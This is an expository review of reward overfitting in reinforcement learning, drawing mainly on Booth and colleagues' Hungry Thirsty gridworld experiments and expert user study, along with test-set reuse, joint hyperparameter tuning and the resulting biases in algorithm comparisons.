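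Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. When they built another version of the ImageNet test set from the images that human annotators had picked most consistently, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original. They could not rule out that reusing the original test set had caused a similar drop in accuracy for every model. Under Booth and colleagues' definition, that would not count as overfitting, because it would not change the models' ranking.

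Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied 120 competitions on the website Kaggle in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Entrants can submit many times and see their scores on a public part of the test data, while scores on a private part decide the final ranking. Some competitions drew as many as 35,000 submissions, yet public and private scores agreed closely. Even among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores differed by only about one percentage point.

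Recht and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why reusing a test set might do little harm. People may act on a test score only when it beats the previous record, which limits how much they learn about the test set. The models people train in practice may also be too similar for reuse to matter much, an explanation that *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) develops. Recht and colleagues found little evidence for preferring one explanation over the other.

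These results are good evidence that adaptivity alone doesn't necessarily invalidate a comparison. They are much weaker evidence about rewards, partly because the samples are much smaller. With 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most about one point either side. With three training runs and a standard deviation of 10 points, it extends about 25 points either side, since the designer must also estimate the spread from those three runs.

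Small samples also caused problems on Kaggle, where Roelofs and colleagues found five competitions scored on accuracy with unusually large gaps between public and private scores. Three had a public or private test set of about 200 examples or fewer. A fourth had about 4,000 examples, but they were recordings of only seven people. Thirty runs of one algorithm in one environment have a similar weakness, because they are thirty measurements of a single learning context. In the fifth competition, the organisers had not split the data randomly into public and private parts. A designer who gives her reward to someone with a different algorithm has much the same problem, because the new algorithm is not a random draw from the ones she used.

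Reward designers also see much more than a score. Most respondents in Booth and colleagues' survey judged their reward by watching the agent, and a video of a failed grasp gives a designer far more information than a leaderboard score. If limited feedback protected image classifiers and Kaggle entrants from overfitting, reward designers have less of that protection. The protection from similarity between models may carry over better, since many reward edits change a weight only slightly. But the discount example shows that a small bonus can completely change the best policy.

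The Kaggle entrants had a private test set, and Recht and colleagues could build a new one, but a reward designer often has no held-out context because she has only one algorithm and does all her tuning on it. In supervised learning, a researcher can choose settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data as a check. Patterson and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has no equivalent general procedure. Researchers have sometimes tuned hyperparameters on five Atari games and then fixed them for all 57, but a reward for lifting a cube does not apply to a different game. To hold out a context for a reward, the designer needs another learner or a modified version of the same task.

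Recht and colleagues tested existing models on new images of the same kind and were reassured that the models kept their order. Even a perfect result on reused test sets, though, would not show whether a reward depends on the learner it was tuned with. The comparable test for a reward would be to repeat the training with new seeds, and a reward that suits its learner would pass. Using the reward with a new learner is a larger change, and Booth and colleagues found that the order of rewards mostly did not hold when the discount factor, learning rate or algorithm changed.

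## Do rewards that work with one algorithm fail with another?

They can, at least in a small simulated world. Booth and colleagues trained agents on thousands of rewards in one gridworld and found some that did well with one algorithm and failed almost completely with another. They retested the clearest cases up to 1,000 times, so we can be confident that this happens. We can be much less certain how often, because they ranked the rewards on only ten runs each.

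### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

The gridworld, Hungry Thirsty, is a modified version of Singh and colleagues' grid. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and each meal relieves hunger for one step. Drinking ends thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 on each step. The food and water are in different, randomly chosen corners, and walls block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps. A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and returns to the water.

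In the 6-by-6 grid, food and water are between 5 and 16 steps apart, depending on which corners they are in. The agent has a 59% chance of avoiding thirst for 5 steps but only a 19% chance for 16.

The task metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward is four numbers, [a, b, c, d]. The agent receives a when hungry and thirsty, b when hungry but not thirsty, c when thirsty but not hungry, and d when neither. The task metric can itself serve as a reward, [0, 0, 1, 1].

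For the largest experiment, Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values between −1 and 1. They removed rewards that obviously favour staying at the water, which left 5,196. The rule they print would leave 3,996 of the 6,561 combinations, so their actual filter must have been more lenient. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes per agent, at discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 and at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25, for a total of about 200,000 training runs.

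Neural networks train too slowly for a search of that size, so the researchers took 107 rewards that experts had written in their user study and trained ten agents on each for 5,000 episodes with four algorithms. These were Q-learning again, DDQN, A2C and PPO. DDQN is a variant of DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning. A2C and PPO instead adjust a policy network directly, and PPO limits how far each update can move the policy.

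They tested three hypotheses: that a reward can work in one learning context and fail in another, that the best reward can differ between contexts, and that rankings of rewards in different contexts are uncorrelated.

### Rewards that succeed in one context and fail in another

After the ten-run search, Booth and colleagues picked the rewards whose scores differed most between two contexts and trained 1,000 new agents on each reward in both contexts. They report totals over all of training. The table shows these totals divided by 2,000, which gives the average number of steps, out of 200 per episode, on which the agent was fed.

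| Reward | Context where it failed | Context where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 6 (γ = 0.99) | 47 (γ = 0.8) |
| [−0.5, −0.5, −0.1, −0.05] | 4 (γ = 0.99) | 48 (γ = 0.5) |
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 5 (γ = 0.5) | 50 (γ = 0.99) |
| [−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 14 (learning rate 0.25) | 39 (learning rate 0.05) |

Their 90% intervals extend about 4 steps either side of these averages, so luck with seeds cannot explain the gaps.

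The Q-learning update suggests why [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] does badly at γ = 0.99. Almost every step gives a reward of −1, so if the estimates start at zero, they must fall towards about −100 at γ = 0.99 but only −5 at γ = 0.8. Until they have fallen, the negative rewards keep the agent exploring instead of eating. At a learning rate of 0.05, the remaining distance halves after about 1,400 visits to each state-action pair at γ = 0.99, and after about 70 at γ = 0.8. A whole run in the 6-by-6 grid allows roughly 900 visits to each pair if the agent spreads them evenly, so at γ = 0.99 it would still be exploring when training ended. A learner with more time or lower starting estimates might do well with the same reward.

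The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] fails at γ = 0.5 for a different reason. It penalises a hungry agent more when the agent is not thirsty, so after drinking, the agent loses an extra 0.05 on every step until it eats. Over a five-step walk, the discounted extra penalties total about 0.10, while the discounted benefit of eating at the end is only about 0.03. The best policy is therefore never to drink, which means never eating either. Even a perfect learner would fail, so the reward is an invalid task specification at that discount factor.

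The comparisons between discount factors therefore mix two effects, since changing γ can change both how well the agent learns and which policy is optimal. Changing the learning rate or the algorithm does not change the optimal policy. The last row of the table is cleaner evidence that a reward can suit one learner and not another, though the gap there is smaller.

The reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] showed the largest gap between algorithms. With DDQN, the agent scored 232,055 over training, an average of 46 fed steps per episode. With A2C, it scored 107, eating about once every 9,300 steps.

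### Does the best reward change too?

In their ten-run search, Booth and colleagues found that the best reward differed between every pair of Q-learning contexts they compared and between five of the six pairs of algorithms. To check the Q-learning results, they reran training 1,000 times with each of the leading rewards. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the best reward from one context beat the top three from another when all of them were used for training in the first context.

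The other two comparisons weaken the claim about discount factors, because the winning reward at γ = 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], also outscored the winners at γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 in the retest. At γ = 0.8, it averaged 54 fed steps per episode, against 44 for the reward the search had picked, [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5]. At γ = 0.5, it scored slightly higher than the winner, 50.3 against 49.4.

This reward, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], is the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55 and then reduced by 0.05. The multiplication makes no difference to Q-learning when its estimates start at zero, and the subtraction encourages a little exploration.

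But it did lose its lead when the learning rate changed.

| Reward | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 49 | 27 | 38 |
| [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 44 | 38 | 41 |

If we weight the two learning rates equally, the disguised task metric meets the definition of an overfit reward, because it wins at a learning rate of 0.05 but loses on average. A designer can evidently stay very close to the task metric and still produce a reward that suits only one learning rate.

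Only PPO and A2C shared the same best reward, which was the plain task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1]. Two other rewards that give nothing to a hungry agent, [0, 0, 5, 10] and [0, 0, 5.5, 10], were also among the best for both. Booth and colleagues note that all their algorithms could learn from the plain metric in this gridworld, so the reward didn't need shaping. The result is encouraging for similar tasks, but people mostly tune rewards when the task metric is too sparse to learn from, and experiments in Hungry Thirsty don't show how well rewards transfer in that case.

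### How similar are the rankings?

A few dramatic failures would matter less if rewards generally kept their order. Booth and colleagues measured how consistent the order was using Kendall's rank correlation, which checks whether the same reward in each pair scores higher in both contexts. It is 1 if every pair keeps its order, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. The right-hand column converts the correlation to the share of pairs that kept their order, ignoring ties.

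| Contexts compared | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 | 46% |

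If the correlations are taken at face value, knowing which of two rewards did better with one algorithm barely helps predict which will do better with another. With 107 rewards, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.13 in either direction, so the negative values don't mean that rewards that are good for one algorithm tend to be bad for the other. Only the correlation between PPO and A2C is clearly different from zero.

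The similarity of the two algorithms is not enough to explain that exception. Both train a policy network and use the same kind of exploration bonus, but DDQN and Q-learning are also closely related, and their rankings did not agree at all. The size of the rewards may partly explain that disagreement. Some experts wrote rewards with values up to 1 and others up to 100, and this difference can affect a neural network much more than tabular Q-learning.

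The choice of rewards probably also lowered the correlations between algorithms. All 107 rewards had passed a check that their optimal policy was right when food and water were in adjacent corners. That check removed many rewards that would have failed with every algorithm. Including them would presumably have raised the correlations, because they would have ranked last with each one.

Each algorithm also ran with a single set of hyperparameters. An expert switching from DDQN to A2C would normally adjust the learning rate before giving up on the reward, but Booth and colleagues did not test how much of the lost performance this would recover.

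### How much of this is noise?

As in Singh and colleagues' experiment, the score covers all of training, so it favours rewards that speed up learning. Suppose one reward gets an agent to 40 fed steps per episode after 200 episodes, and another gets it to 50 after 1,000. Over 2,000 episodes, the agent with the first reward scores about 72,000 points and the agent with the second about 50,000, even though the second ends up better. Fast learning is a reasonable goal, but a low score here may mean only that the agent needed longer. Rankings based on the final agents might agree either more or less across contexts than rankings based on this score.

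Noise is a more serious problem for the correlations. If the true ranking of the rewards were the same in two contexts, but luck contributed as much to the ten-run averages as real differences did, the expected correlation would be about 0.33 instead of 1 (assuming normally distributed scores). A low correlation can therefore come from noisy scores as well as from rewards that suit particular learners.

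To separate the two, we would want to run the same context twice with new seeds and correlate the rankings. The correlation of 0.07 between the rankings from γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 would be striking if the γ = 0.99 rankings correlated at 0.8 with a repeat, but almost uninformative if they correlated at only 0.1. Booth and colleagues do not report a correlation between repeated runs.

Their retests show that ten runs can badly misrank rewards. The search ranked [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] at γ = 0.8 above a reward that was actually better by about ten fed steps per episode. Each new agent gets a new placement of food and water from 12 possibilities, so in ten runs one reward can easily get more placements with short walks than another.

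Still, noise probably isn't the whole explanation. To lower a perfect correlation to 0.07, noise would have to contribute about eight times as much variance as real differences between rewards. In the 1,000-run retests, real averages ranged from 3 to 54 fed steps, although Booth and colleagues chose many of those rewards for being extreme. If most of the 5,196 rewards perform about equally well, their order could still be mostly noise.

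Their data may already contain a partial answer. The 5,196 rewards include several hundred pairs that differ only by a constant factor, such as [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.1] and [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.05]. If Q-learning's value estimates start at zero, it treats the two rewards in each pair identically, so any difference between their scores is due to chance. Someone could use these pairs to measure the noise without training another agent.

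Booth and colleagues singled out the reward that scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C because these ten-run averages were so far apart. They then trained 30 more agents with each algorithm. The new averages, taken from the centres of their intervals, were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap fell by nearly half, from 232,000 to 124,000. It remained statistically significant, so the reward does suit DDQN better, but the ten-run scores exaggerated the difference, as happens when researchers select on noisy scores.

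Both figures are totals over training, so this comparison assumes that the retest ran for as many episodes as the original test. The paper gives 5,000 episodes for these algorithms and mentions no different length for the retest. However, the widths of the intervals imply that scores could span at most about 225,000 points, the same range as for the Q-learning runs of 2,000 episodes, and the original DDQN average was higher than that. Either the intervals are too narrow or the retest was shorter. A retest of 3,000 episodes could account for almost the whole drop with DDQN but not for the rise with A2C from 107 to 15,000, so the A2C result is the safer evidence of selection on noise. For instance, if one A2C run in ten scored 150,000 and the rest scored nothing, a set of ten runs would include no successful run 35% of the time.

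### Tuning rewards and hyperparameters together

If the best reward depends on the hyperparameters, tuning one while holding the other fixed may miss the best combination. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) tested this in larger environments than Hungry Thirsty.

They began with PPO on Lunar Lander, scoring each agent by how quickly it landed. For each pair of one hyperparameter and one reward weight, they tried every combination of 100 values of each and trained ten agents per combination, or 100,000 runs per pair. The best weight for distance to the landing pad changed a lot with the hyperparameters. The best weight for velocity changed less, and the best weight for tilting hardly changed at all and was usually near zero. Some ranges of the reward weights gave poor results at every value of the hyperparameter.

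Dierkes and colleagues then searched for good settings with DEHB, the method Eimer and colleagues had used for hyperparameters. DEHB gives many settings a short training run and continues only with the promising ones. They used it to tune the reward weights alone, the hyperparameters alone, and both together, with the same total amount of training in each case. They ran each search five times and retrained every winning setting on ten new seeds.

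The tasks were Lunar Lander, walking with a four-legged robot (Ant), walking with a humanoid robot, and Wipe, in which a robot arm cleans a table. The experiments used both PPO and SAC, an algorithm that also gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, which makes it sensitive to the size of the reward. The table gives median scores on the task metric.

| Task and algorithm | Reward weights only | Hyperparameters only | Both |
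|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, PPO (lower is better) | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC (lower is better) | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Ant, SAC | 7,927 | 8,282 | 8,199 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 108 | 132 | 136 |

Joint tuning improved on the better of the two separate searches by 13% for Humanoid with PPO, 14% for Humanoid with SAC and 12% for Lunar Lander with PPO. It roughly matched the better search in the other cases except Ant with PPO, where tuning only the hyperparameters was slightly but significantly better. Since nobody knows in advance which of the two needs more work, Dierkes and colleagues recommend joint tuning as standard practice.

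These gains don't prove that rewards and hyperparameters depend on each other, though, because tuning both can beat tuning one even when the best choice for each is independent of the other. A direct test would combine the separately tuned reward with the separately tuned hyperparameters and compare the result with joint tuning. The 100-by-100 searches on Lunar Lander are better evidence of dependence, but they cover only one task and one algorithm.

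The best settings for Humanoid hint that some tuning carries over between algorithms. The default reward puts 20% of its total weight on distance travelled and most of the rest on staying upright. Separate searches for PPO and SAC found best settings that put 71% and 66% on distance, respectively. The task metric was distance, so both searches may have corrected the same mismatch between the default reward and the metric. The overall size of the reward differed much more and was nearly four times as large for SAC. These figures come from one setting per algorithm, and Dierkes and colleagues did not train either algorithm on the other's best reward.

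### Has anyone repeated the test in a larger environment?

No one appears to have published a replication of the ranking experiment, either in Hungry Thirsty or in a larger environment. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* reuses the gridworld and some of the rewards that experts wrote for Booth and colleagues, but uses them to study how people choose between rewards. Researchers now treat the learning algorithm as part of the reward design problem. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), for example, lists it as an input, alongside the environment and the target policy.

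Recent experiments in larger environments mostly change the task or how rewards are produced while keeping the learner the same. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that only four of 30 design choices for reward-writing software clearly helped in tests on nine tasks. The researchers conclude that choices based on intuition often fail to transfer across tasks and methods. This fits Booth and colleagues' findings, but a method for writing rewards can fail to transfer even if each reward it writes would suit any learner. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a test of automatically selected rewards on a task held out from the search, with PPO as the learner throughout.

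*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated variation due to the reward from variation due to the training run. On DoorKey, a gridworld in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the researchers trained an agent on each of five reward functions written by a language model, using the same five seeds for each. They attributed 96% of the variance in success to the reward, with an interval from 66% to 100%. On simulated robots, the training run and unexplained variation mattered more. If the same holds for other rewards, ten runs might rank rewards quite reliably on a task like DoorKey but poorly on a walking robot. The study used only PPO, and the paper explicitly does not claim that its rewards would work with other algorithms.

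The closest parallel comes from rewards learned from human preferences. Researchers usually judge such a reward by the policy that was trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used the finished rewards to train new policies from scratch, and some of the rewards failed. The failures occurred both in small tabular environments and in continuous control, where an agent sets quantities such as the forces on a robot's joints. A learned reward can apparently depend on the policy it was trained with, which makes it more plausible that a hand-tuned reward depends on its learner outside Hungry Thirsty too. But a learned reward is usually a neural network that can go wrong in situations missing from its training data, whereas a hand-written formula has no training data.

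## Do experts overfit rewards when they design them by hand?

Many experts probably overfit the rewards they design by hand, but we can't tell how many from the evidence. Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task and concluded that 15 of the 22 they could assess had overfit. Their test would also classify someone as overfitting if they had bad luck or picked a worse reward. They have stronger evidence of another fault, since 16 of the 30 submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong for some placements of the food and water.

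### A one-hour session

The participants came from four US research universities. To count as an expert, a person had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a class that covered it in depth. Seventeen were PhD students, five were master's students doing research, seven were advanced undergraduates and one was a postdoctoral researcher.

Each participant received $40 for a one-hour session. They used an interactive notebook to choose a reward, an algorithm and its hyperparameters, then train an agent. The notebook plotted the agent's fed steps per episode, its return under the participant's own reward, and a map of where it spent its time. Participants talked aloud as they worked. They had to train at least three agents, but could train the same one three times. After 55 minutes, they submitted their best combination of reward, algorithm and hyperparameters.

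Booth and colleagues promised a $10 bonus to anyone whose submission ranked in the top ten when the researchers trained an agent on it. They would train the agent with the participant's own algorithm and hyperparameters, so participants had no incentive to design a reward that worked with other algorithms. But the researchers told participants that the food and water would be in random corners, so participants knew that their reward had to work for every placement.

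The first 12 participants struggled with the 6-by-6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4-by-4 grid, where food and water are only 3 to 9 steps apart.

Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 28 of the 30 tried at least two. Training time may explain why they didn't try more. On the researchers' machine, a full run of 5,000 episodes took about 3 minutes with DDQN, 7 with PPO and 8.5 with A2C. At that speed, someone using A2C could complete only six full runs in 55 minutes, though participants could stop a run early. Because the food and water were in different places for each new agent, a participant comparing two rewards might have tested one with the food nearby and the other with it far away.

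All but one of the participants (97%) shaped their reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task metric. Booth and colleagues see this as a sign that experts tend to shape rewards even when they don't need to. In the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, 10 of 11 participants also settled on a dense reward. But the Hungry Thirsty participants could not have known in advance that the metric would be enough. Their bonus also depended on performance over all of training, so anything that sped up learning was worth trying. Still, it is surprising that so few people stuck with the metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], when they could have tested it in a few minutes.

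### The overfitting result

To test for overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three algorithms (DDQN, PPO and A2C) on every reward a participant had tried, using fixed hyperparameters. They counted a participant as having overfit if any rejected reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 points with at least one algorithm. Each score is the total number of fed steps over 5,000 episodes, so 20,000 points is an average of 4 fed steps per episode.

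They left out people who had tried only one reward and people whose submitted reward was invalid even when food and water were close together. Of the 22 people who remained, 15 (68%) had overfit by this test. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 45% to 86%.

Participant P20, for example, tried the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] and later submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With DDQN, the rejected reward averaged 138,092 points, or about 28 fed steps per episode. The submitted reward averaged 1,031, or about one fed step every five episodes.

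Dividing P20's final reward by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is quite close to the rejected one. Knox notes in his slides that multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change its optimal policies, so the factor of 100 did not change the agent's goal. But it made the numbers that DDQN's network had to predict 100 times larger, while the learning rate stayed the same. This probably explains most of the collapse, though the small changes in the reward's proportions could also have contributed.

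Other participants' comments suggest how someone might arrive at a factor of 100. P27 reasoned that the scaling factor must be very large because the agent might rarely see food, while P25 had heard that scaling was important. P20's final reward also had one of the nine largest performance gaps between PPO and A2C. If P20 was using the algorithm that performed better, the large factor may have looked like an improvement.

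### Is 68% too high?

By Booth and colleagues' definition, an overfit reward must beat the alternative in the context where the designer tuned it. Their test of participants doesn't check this, because it discards each participant's algorithm and hyperparameters. If someone tried two rewards and submitted the one that was worse with every algorithm, including their own, they chose poorly but did not overfit. The test would still count them as overfitting, so discarding the participants' setups pushes the 68% up.

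The share of participants counted as overfitting is also higher because a loss with any one of three algorithms is enough. Someone who tried four rewards had rejected three, and comparing each of these on three algorithms gives nine chances to be counted. In an appendix, Booth and colleagues instead average each reward's score over the three algorithms before comparing. By this measure, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfit. For example, participant P28 submitted a reward that averaged 8,793 points and had rejected one that averaged 35,367.

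The 24 seem to include the two people who tried only one reward and so could not fail the test. Without them, the figure is 11 of 22, or 50%. A reward that loses by 20,000 on average must lose by that much or more with at least one algorithm, so the stricter measure could only remove people from the original 15, and it removed four.

The 20,000-point threshold can make the count too low or too high. It excludes small but real losses, and it can also include differences caused by luck. In the retest described earlier, A2C's average for one unchanged reward went from 107 to about 15,000.

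Suppose a participant tried four equally good rewards, so that any difference between their scores was luck. The table shows how often each measure would still count this person as having overfit, if the scores are independent and normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of a ten-agent average | Loss with any one algorithm | Loss on the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% | under 0.1% |
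| 10,000 | 44% | 2% |
| 20,000 | 83% | 24% |

A standard deviation of 10,000 amounts to only 2 fed steps per episode. On the 6-by-6 grid, a good agent can be fed for roughly 78 of the 200 steps when food and water are 5 steps apart, but for only about 19 when they are 16 apart. Random placement of food and water could therefore produce this much noise by itself for rewards that agents learn from successfully. Rewards that always fail have much less noise, because their scores stay near zero. Luck cannot plausibly explain P20's gap of 137,000 points, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps.

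Some of the 15 may also have had an invalid reward rather than an overfit one. Only 14 participants submitted a reward that was valid with food and water at opposite corners, so at least 8 of the 22 did not. A reward that is invalid in that layout can lose with every algorithm whenever the food is far away.

The test lowers the figure because it compares the submitted reward only with others that the same person tried, whereas the definition allows a comparison with any reward. For example, someone who tried two equally poor rewards would not be counted as overfitting.

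Around half is probably a better estimate than two-thirds, and even that includes people who may have simply chosen badly. Booth (2024) summarises the finding more strongly in *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, saying that experts write rewards "with respect to the RL algorithm, not independently". P20's reward fits this description, but the test cannot show that the description holds for the group because it ignores which algorithm each person used.

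### Rewards that make waiting pay

Booth and colleagues tested rewards with value iteration, which calculates the optimal policy directly from a complete description of the environment. Their results on invalid rewards therefore do not depend on a learning algorithm or on lucky training runs. They calculated optimal policies for the task metric and for each participant's reward paired with that participant's discount factor. A reward was valid for a given placement if its optimal policy kept the agent fed for as many steps as the metric's did.

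| Placement of food and water | 6-by-6 grid | 4-by-4 grid | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close together, in adjacent corners | 10 of 12 | 15 of 18 | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| As far apart as possible, in opposite corners | 4 of 12 | 10 of 18 | 14 of 30 (47%) |

(The exclusions in the overfitting test imply 24 valid rewards for the close placement, not 25, but one person makes little difference.)

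P23's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], passed when the food was nearby and failed when it was far away. The reward gives 0.5 on every step when the agent is hungry but not thirsty. An agent can collect this without ever eating, by standing at the water and drinking whenever it gets thirsty. It then gets 0.5 on each of ten steps without thirst, on average, followed by −0.05 on one thirsty step, for a total of 4.95 over 11 steps, or 0.45 per step.

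To do better than this, the agent has to reach the food before it gets thirsty. Its chance of doing so is 0.73 if the food is 3 steps away but only 0.39 if it is 9 steps away. If it succeeds, it receives 1.0 instead of 0.5 on most of the steps when it eats. Once thirsty, it has to walk back to the water, receiving −0.05 on most steps instead of the 0.5 it would have received by waiting.

The table compares the two policies over many trips, ignoring discounting and the 200-step limit.

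| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Average meals per trip | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Average thirsty steps per trip | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| Reward per step from fetching food | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Reward per step from waiting at the water | 0.45 | 0.45 |

At 3 steps, fetching food earns more reward than waiting, so the reward encodes the task. At 9 steps, waiting earns more, and a perfect learner would never eat. The better choice changes between 6 and 7 steps. If P23 had changed the second number from 0.5 to −0.05, waiting at the water would have earned −0.05 on every step, and fetching food would have been better at any distance.

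A participant could easily miss this fault. Opposite corners account for 4 of the 12 possible placements, so someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing that arrangement. Even if it came up, an agent that stood at the water might have seemed to need more training.

### Rating states instead of adding up rewards

Booth and colleagues traced many invalid rewards to the way people thought about the four numbers. They used thematic analysis, in which researchers summarise every statement in a transcript and group the summaries into broader themes. The 30 sessions produced 990 summaries, which they grouped into 212 detailed themes and then into 10 general ones.

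In 25 of the 30 sessions (83%), the participant rated how good each state was and turned the ratings into rewards. P25, for example, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. P25 therefore set the rewards to −1.0 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty, and 1.0 for neither. Each judgement seems sensible for a single moment, but the optimal policy is to drink forever because the agent can collect the 0.3 repeatedly.

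Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit each state. P5 noticed that a penalty for being hungry and thirsty would apply on every step of the walk back to the water. P23 also warned that the agent would stay at the water instead of looking for food if it got a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, especially if it was also penalized for being both, but still submitted a reward with this combination.

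Booth and colleagues conclude that neglecting how rewards accumulate was the main cause of invalid rewards. They give examples of how this can happen but do not report whether people who rated states submitted invalid rewards more often than those who didn't. The totals imply that at least 9 of the 14 people with fully valid rewards also rated states, so rating states does not always produce an invalid reward. The result depends on the reward values and the distance to the food, and it is hard to judge without adding up the rewards.

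Knox asks in his slides whether the word "reward" is part of the problem. In everyday use, a reward is given for something good that has just happened, which encourages a designer to judge each state separately. Booth and colleagues also cite earlier work by Knox and Stone in which non-experts made a similar mistake when training agents through feedback.

The transcripts also show that participants had reasons for many of their edits. About half of them pointed out a specific error before changing their reward. Others, such as P28, who gave one state "some arbitrary small value", were closer to guessing.

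### From one hour to months of tuning

Overfitting could be worse in real projects than in this study. These participants tried about four rewards, while a research team may edit a reward for months, which would give it more chances to fit the reward to one learner. Booth and colleagues also chose a reward format with only four numbers to set, which left little room for overfitting. A robot reward with a dozen weights would leave more.

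But a team with months can also repeat its runs with new seeds, test more placements and notice when a robot stands still. An hour was too short for much of this, so some participants probably submitted rewards they would have rejected with more time. The study does not show which effect is larger.

The participants' inexperience is a smaller concern. All but one were students, and some may have qualified by taking a single class, but students also write many of the rewards in academic research. The validity result is the most likely to hold outside the study, because people with relevant training made these mistakes with only four numbers to set. Teams on longer projects would catch some of these mistakes, but only in situations they thought to test.

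The study does not show whether repeated editing made the rewards more overfit. In his slides, Knox sketches such overfitting as performance that rises with the designer's algorithm at each revision and eventually falls with other algorithms. Booth and colleagues tested every reward that each participant tried, so they could have compared early rewards with later ones, but they report only how many people's final choices were outperformed by an alternative. A participant whose first reward did best in every test and whose last did worst would count towards the 68%, even though their edits had not fitted the reward to any algorithm.

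## What does a tuned reward do to published comparisons between algorithms?

A reward tuned with one algorithm can make that algorithm look better than the others in a comparison. This can happen even when researchers train every algorithm on the same reward, as they usually do, because the shared reward may suit one of them. In documented cases, the choice of reward changed the result of a comparison, but it is unknown how often this has happened in published work.

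### Two rewards, two winners

Booth and colleagues argue that overfitting a reward to one algorithm undermines any comparison with another algorithm on that reward. Suppose one team edits a reward until its algorithm, A, does well, and another team does the same for its algorithm, B. Each team then trains the other's algorithm on its own finished reward. The success rates here are invented.

| | Reward tuned with A | Reward tuned with B |
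|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 85% | 60% |
| Algorithm B | 65% | 80% |

The first team reports that A is better by 20 points, and the second reports the same margin for B. Both reports are true, and running more seeds would only make each team more confident in its result.

Which algorithm is better depends on what the reader plans to do. For someone who will tune a reward for whichever algorithm they pick, the relevant comparison is 85% with 80%, which favors A. A reader who has to use someone else's reward might care more about the average over both rewards, which is 72.5% for each algorithm.

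Part of such a reversal occurred in Booth and colleagues' gridworld. One reward worked far better for DDQN than for A2C, yet A2C could learn the same task when the reward was the task metric itself.

The same problem affects ablations, in which researchers remove one component of a system to see whether it mattered. Suppose algorithm A includes an exploration bonus, and its success rate falls from 85% to 55% without it. The team concludes that the bonus adds 30 points. But they tuned the reward with the bonus on, so they didn't need a reward that encouraged exploration. If they had retuned it with the bonus off, they might have added a small penalty on every step, which makes some learners explore, and reached 80%. The bonus would then add only 5 points.

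The bias can also work against a new method. If the team had finished tuning the reward before they thought of the bonus, the reward would already have made up for the missing bonus, and adding it might have seemed pointless.

### When the reward is also the score

The invented teams measured success separately from the reward, but Booth and colleagues note that researchers often use the reward itself as the measure, which adds a second bias. Suppose A tends to grasp the cube from above, and its designer has added a bonus for keeping the gripper above the cube. B grasps from the side and lifts the cube just as often. B's return is lower because it misses the bonus, so a paper that reports only returns will rank B below A.

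Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, encountered this problem in standard walking benchmarks. In one, a simulated humanoid receives 5 points for every step on which it has not fallen, so it collects almost 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. Other researchers had counted the task as learned at 2,500 points in one paper and 5,280 in another. A motionless humanoid would have passed the first threshold and come within about 300 points of the second. Mania and colleagues set their threshold at 6,000 instead.

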